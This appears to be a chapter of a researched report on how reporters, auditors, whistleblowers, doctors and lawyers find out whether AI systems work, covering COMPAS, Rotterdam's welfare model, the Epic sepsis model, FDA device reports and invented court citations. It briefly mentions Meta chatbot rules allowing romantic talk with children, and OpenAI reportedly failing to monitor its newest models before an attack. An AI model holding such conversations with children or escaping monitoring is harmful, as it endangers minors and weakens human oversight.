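For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 records requests in 23 US states about six programs, including ones that predicted where crime would happen and which children were at risk of abuse. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania sent both its algorithm and substantial detail about how the county had developed it. Some agencies said their contracts barred them from releasing any documents. Many said they had no relevant documents, and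 Brauneis and Goodman found that this lack of records was a bigger obstacle than trade secrecy.

Brauneis and Goodman concluded that agencies need to write down what they want a program to achieve and how well it works, and to make suppliers explain how they built it. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes using government contracts for this. An agency could weigh a supplier's openness alongside its price, or refuse to buy from firms that won't share data. This would probably work best for large buyers, since a supplier can more easily turn down a small town's business.

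A strong records law helps but doesn't guarantee an answer. Selin and Butcher (2024) sent the same request to 248 American state agencies and found that the strictness of a state's law only partly explained what agencies released. An agency's leadership and the kind of work it did also mattered. A reporter who gets nothing from one agency may do better with another that uses the same program.

### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

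ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, for its 2016 study of COMPAS partly because Florida has strong records laws. The county used COMPAS scores to help decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used scores from the sheriff's office for all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were awaiting trial. The reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would be arrested for a new offence within two years, then checked whether that had happened.

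| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. The scores were based on 137 questions, none of them about race, but a program can produce such a gap from other facts, such as earlier arrests.

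Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, defended it using the standard in the table's last row. ProPublica's own data show the two groups nearly equal by that standard.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used a short formula to prove why a program generally cannot satisfy both sides. Call the share of a group that police rearrest *p*. Of the people with a worrying score, a share *v* are rearrested. Of all those rearrested, the program misses a share *m* by giving them a low score. The share of people not rearrested who nevertheless get a worrying score is then:

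p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

To see why, take a group of N people. Police rearrest pN of them, and the program correctly warns about pN(1 − m) of those. A share *v* of all warnings are correct, so the number of false warnings is pN(1 − m) × (1 − v)/v. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people whom police did not rearrest gives the formula.

If *v* were 60% and *m* were 40% for both groups, the program would satisfy Northpointe and miss equal shares of reoffenders. Only the first term of the formula would still differ. It is 1.06 for Black defendants in Broward County and 0.65 for white ones, so among defendants who were not rearrested, 42% of Black defendants and 26% of white ones would get false warnings. The program could equalize these rates by missing more of the Black defendants who reoffend, but then *m* would differ.

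Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore appear in any program of similar accuracy that met Northpointe's standard and missed the same share of reoffenders in each group. The gap is still harmful, since a person who stays in jail because of a false warning loses as much whatever the gap's cause. The rearrest rates are also a doubtful measure of who reoffends. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they will catch more of the people who break the law there, and neither ProPublica's standard nor Northpointe's would reveal it.

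ProPublica published its data, which let other people find its mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the reporters had left out people they had followed for less than two years, unless those people were rearrested. This raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the error hardly changes the shares of false warnings and missed reoffenders, so the main finding still holds.

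The same records also revealed a problem with how the test scored women. About 48% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61% of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Rotterdam gives up its model

Reporters usually need the model itself to learn which facts about a person produced a score. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries for the code, training data and model files of programs that score people seeking public services.

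Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model file, and it did so after a year of negotiations. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) recounts that the reporters got the training data by luck, when officials sent them charts without realising that the charts' source code contained it. Privacy exemptions exist to protect this kind of information about real welfare recipients, so requesters elsewhere can't count on getting it.

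The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a score for their risk of fraud, using 315 facts about them. Officials considered the scores when choosing whom to investigate. The reporters ran the model on their own computers, so they could change one fact about a person, such as their sex or how well they spoke Dutch, and see how the score changed. Lighthouse Reports and its co-publisher, the magazine WIRED, concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was inaccurate.

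Rotterdam had paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that residents could not find out whether it had flagged them. The reporters therefore did not end its use, but they measured bias that the auditors had only said was possible. The city deserves some credit for negotiating with the reporters for a year, since dozens of other cities gave them less. But it also got the worst headlines, which gives other cities a reason to refuse similar requests.

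### Requests for officials' chats

A records request can also show how officials use an ordinary chatbot. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT conversations that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had in his official role. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year the journalist Nate Sanford obtained thousands of pages of chats from the Washington state cities of Everett and Bellingham, whose staff had used ChatGPT for work such as drafting emails and policy documents.

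These disclosures did not require OpenAI's consent, because the public bodies held copies of the chats. The chats show what an official asked and what ChatGPT answered, but not whether the answer changed a decision. A reporter may find nothing if officials use a private account or delete their chats.

### Registers and state auditors

A reporter has to know that a program exists before asking about it. Some governments therefore publish registers of the algorithms they use, with a short description of each. The quality of a register depends on whether agencies fill it in.

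Since February 2024, British government departments have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. The rule is government policy, not a statute, and does not bind police forces or local councils. According to parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the register held 33 records by January 2025, far too few to cover the government's use of such tools.

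The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and is larger, but it has been mostly voluntary. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending and administration for parliament, asked 70 government organisations what AI they used. They listed 433 systems, but only about 5% were in the register. Some of the systems were still experiments, which makes the gap less serious than it sounds, but a resident who found no entry for an agency could not have concluded that it used no AI.

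State auditors can get past many of the obstacles that stop reporters. The Court of Audit has a legal right to the central government's documents, and for a 2022 report it examined nine algorithms in detail. They included programs that helped assess rent benefit claims, check whether people were medically fit to drive and predict where crime would occur. The auditors checked each algorithm against the same published list of requirements, which covered who was responsible for the algorithm, the quality of its data and model, privacy and computer security.

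Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias, even though it could keep sending officers back to places they already watched closely. The migration directorate and the national identity-data office had outsourced their algorithms without settling who was responsible for what. Some of these agencies could not have answered a reporter's questions even if they had wanted to, like the American agencies that told Brauneis and Goodman they had no documents.

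The Court of Audit chose which nine algorithms to examine, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fall short. The court cannot order an agency to fix anything, but parliament gets its reports, and the agencies have to respond to them in public.

### When a company's documents leak

Records laws don't cover documents that only a private company holds. Even documents a company has sent to the state may be exempt, as AI incident reports are in California. Outsiders sometimes learn what a company knew only because an employee leaks it.

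In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the examples of such conversations were mistaken and removed them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the report, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about children's safety. By the end of the month Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

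Someone posing as a child could have discovered that Meta's chatbots gave such answers, but only the document showed that the company's written rules allowed them and that its legal and policy staff had approved those rules. The document did not show how often children had these conversations. Finding that out would require Meta's logs.

Employees take a large risk when they leak. In 2024, current and former staff of leading AI companies published an open letter, which VentureBeat printed in full in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They wanted companies to stop punishing criticism and to set up an anonymous way to warn the board, regulators and independent experts.

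### SB 53's protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 met part of that demand. Since January 2026, a developer covered by the law may not punish certain employees for reporting that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employees need reasonable grounds for believing this, but the danger does not have to be illegal. The law also protects them if they report a violation of SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

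California's AI law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed that a monitoring tool had stopped working would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

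The word "catastrophic" narrows the protection further. SB 53 would not have protected an employee who gave Meta's chatbot rules to Reuters. The danger to children was serious but not catastrophic in the law's sense, and a news agency is not on the law's list of recipients. One argument for leaving out the press is that journalists can publish a company's secrets, while officials normally have to protect them. But leaving it out means that staff have to trust the authorities to act on what they report.

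### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. The company says an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

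The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said he was told he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

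Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the case on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, says OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the attack. The setting does not show that anyone shared a secret, since people also use it for ordinary privacy, though an employer has reason to worry about disappearing work messages.

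The two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as confidential. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. A researcher might think an outside investigator needed such details to understand the attack, while a security team might think they would help the next attacker. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared, so outsiders cannot tell which view is more reasonable. Even a court might struggle to establish what they shared if the messages have disappeared.

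The law probably would not have protected the researchers in either case. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, wrote on X that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, though he did not conclude that OpenAI was right to fire anyone. His position is easier to defend for a group that has no relationship with the company than for METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate. Staff who fear being fired for how they talk to an invited investigator may say less, and the investigator has no way to know what they left out.

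Casar's letter also cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Casar had questioned OpenAI about its security before he learned of the newspaper's account, but the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings.

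## How do professions find out whether the AI they use works?

Doctors and lawyers have an advantage over most outsiders because they use the AI themselves and can compare its output with their own cases. In medicine, that comparison can take a lot of work.

### Why a hospital can't rely on the maker's figure

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk.

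Makers often describe a tool's accuracy with a number called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a tool that predicts sepsis, this is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1.

The figure may not hold in another hospital. A cancer centre's patients may have abnormal blood tests for reasons other than sepsis. Recording habits also differ. One hospital may run a blood count within an hour of a patient's arrival, while another may run it much later, leaving the software with less data.

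Even if the software separates sick patients from healthy ones equally well everywhere, its alarms are less trustworthy where sepsis is rarer. Suppose it catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 700 (7%) | 200 (2%) |
| True alarms | 420 | 120 |
| False alarms | 930 | 980 |
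| Share of alarms that are true | 31% | 11% |

The AUROC would be the same in both hospitals, because it doesn't depend on how many patients are in each group. But about nine in ten alarms in Hospital B would be false, and nurses there might stop responding to alarms.

Hospitals therefore need external validation, which means testing a tool on patients other than those its maker used to develop it.

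### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic patient record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic had developed it using 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In June 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation that compared the sepsis model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alarms were true, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

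Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by recognising cases that doctors have already noticed.

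Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had set a low alarm threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. It also wouldn't have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

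Epic more convincingly pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Those alarms might have saved lives. But the model raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 stays for each of those patients.

A second Michigan study, of 77,000 patients, tested how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those from before the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors use when they suspect infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the model was picking up signs in the records that doctors already suspected infection.

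Results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists nine hospitals where the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worst in the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates. The review combined outside tests of several Epic models, and three of the models did clearly worse than Epic had reported. But Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79, almost the same as the company's figure of 0.80.

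### What changed, and a test of the new model

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company started work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out. The study's publicity therefore cannot have been the original reason for the new model. The model uses an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

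*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested an updated commercial model for predicting sepsis in four American health systems, using scores the model produced during 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays. Each health system had adjusted the model beforehand. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold in each one at the level that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

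| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis wrongly flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alarms that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site, and still did well when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But at each site, at least 74% of its alarms were false. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate but not the lowest share of true alarms, because the model wrongly flagged few of its patients. If it had flagged 17% of patients without sepsis there, as it did in Michigan, only about 6% of the alarms would have been true.

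The thresholds matter as well. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 to Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of cases.

The study left out some patients for whom the model could not give a reliable score, including 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count. The researchers also identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alarm could prompt those orders and so appear correct, though this is less worrying because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model arrived. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a case. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

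As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new model, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. Hospitals do not always replace a tool after a poor result is published. Many also adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

### What reaches the device database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI products. It publishes reports of harm and faults in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* set out who has to report:

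| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions of the same kind | Manufacturer | 30 days |
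| Hospital or nursing home | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals must report a death or injury when somebody suspects that a device contributed to it. They can also report malfunctions, but they don't have to.

A report names the device and its manufacturer, gives the date and type of event, and describes what happened. Codes classify the device problem and the harm to the patient. Other fields record the reporter's occupation and whether the manufacturer examined the device. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details before publication. It warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that a report doesn't prove the device caused the harm. It also warns against calculating rates from the reports, partly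 because they don't show how often people use each device.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to 823 AI devices. A machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with an app accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but its table does not support this, since the four most-reported product types make up only 82%. A manufacturer with many reports may simply be more diligent about filing them.

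None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Dates and occupations were missing more often than in reports on devices generally. Some classifications were misleading. Both reports labelled as deaths concerned users of the glucose meter, but one relative said the death was unrelated and the other gave no sign that the meter was involved.

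*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found MAUDE entries for only 52 of 903 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, and 22 of those recalled devices appeared neither in MAUDE nor in safety notices from 18 European countries. The researchers searched by device and company name, so they may have missed some entries, but a clean record in MAUDE is still weak evidence that a device works.

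Reporting problems extend beyond AI. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of reports in which manufacturers summarise several events. In 11% of these reports, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

The FDA planned to replace MAUDE with a new system by the end of May 2026, although *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in July. The new system should make searching easier, but it doesn't change what companies must report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

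### Why a wrong output may not look like a fault

A broken infusion pump may sound an alarm or stop, but a sepsis model that misses a case shows a low score, just as it does for a healthy patient. If the patient gets worse, the doctor treats the sepsis and may never look back at the score.

Predictions expressed as probabilities are even harder to fault. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient doesn't have it, the device may still be right, because one in five such patients should be free of the disease. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high. A doctor who sees only a few of those patients may not notice, and no single case would justify a report.

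Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA updates every three months on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use their devices. These updates could reveal problems before anyone connects them with an injury. They would still depend on manufacturers knowing how their devices perform, which requires hospitals' data on patients' outcomes.

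### Invented cases in court

Lawyers who use chatbots for research face a more visible kind of error. A chatbot can invent a court decision with a plausible name and reference. The other side's lawyers have a strong reason to look up the decisions cited against them, and judges and their staff check them too.

In 2023, in the first well-known American case of lawyers citing decisions invented by AI, the airline Avianca told a New York judge that its lawyers could not find several decisions a passenger's lawyers had cited. The judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce the decisions, and they submitted texts that ChatGPT had made up.

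Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of such cases. It had 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The total was 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

Charlotin's list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before a judge ruled on them. Like other counts of incidents, it doesn't give an error rate.

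Courts and professional bodies can punish lawyers who don't check their work, and several have reserved severe penalties for those who also lied about it:

- Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, including neglecting clients (reported in Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)).
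- A federal appeals court suspended an immigration lawyer for six months in June 2026 over invented material in a brief and false statements about using AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) extended the suspension to the immigration courts.
- A Canadian tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT, as described by Mach (2026), in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license*.

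A British tribunal banned a foreign lawyer for repeatedly failing to check AI-assisted submissions, according to *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026).

Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a cited decision exists. There may be no such simple check for a missed diagnosis. Doctors may not learn of it until the patient has gone home or died, and even then they may not know whether an earlier warning would have helped. Hospitals also have no opponent who checks each prediction the way an opposing lawyer checks a brief.

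Some legal errors are nearly as hard to find. A chatbot may cite a real decision but misstate what the court held, and someone has to read the decision to notice. It may also miss a precedent that would have won the case, which the other side has no reason to point out. Specialist legal research tools have these weaknesses too. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found that leading tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The researchers put a set of legal questions to each tool and checked every answer, much as the Michigan team checked the sepsis scores against what happened to the patients.
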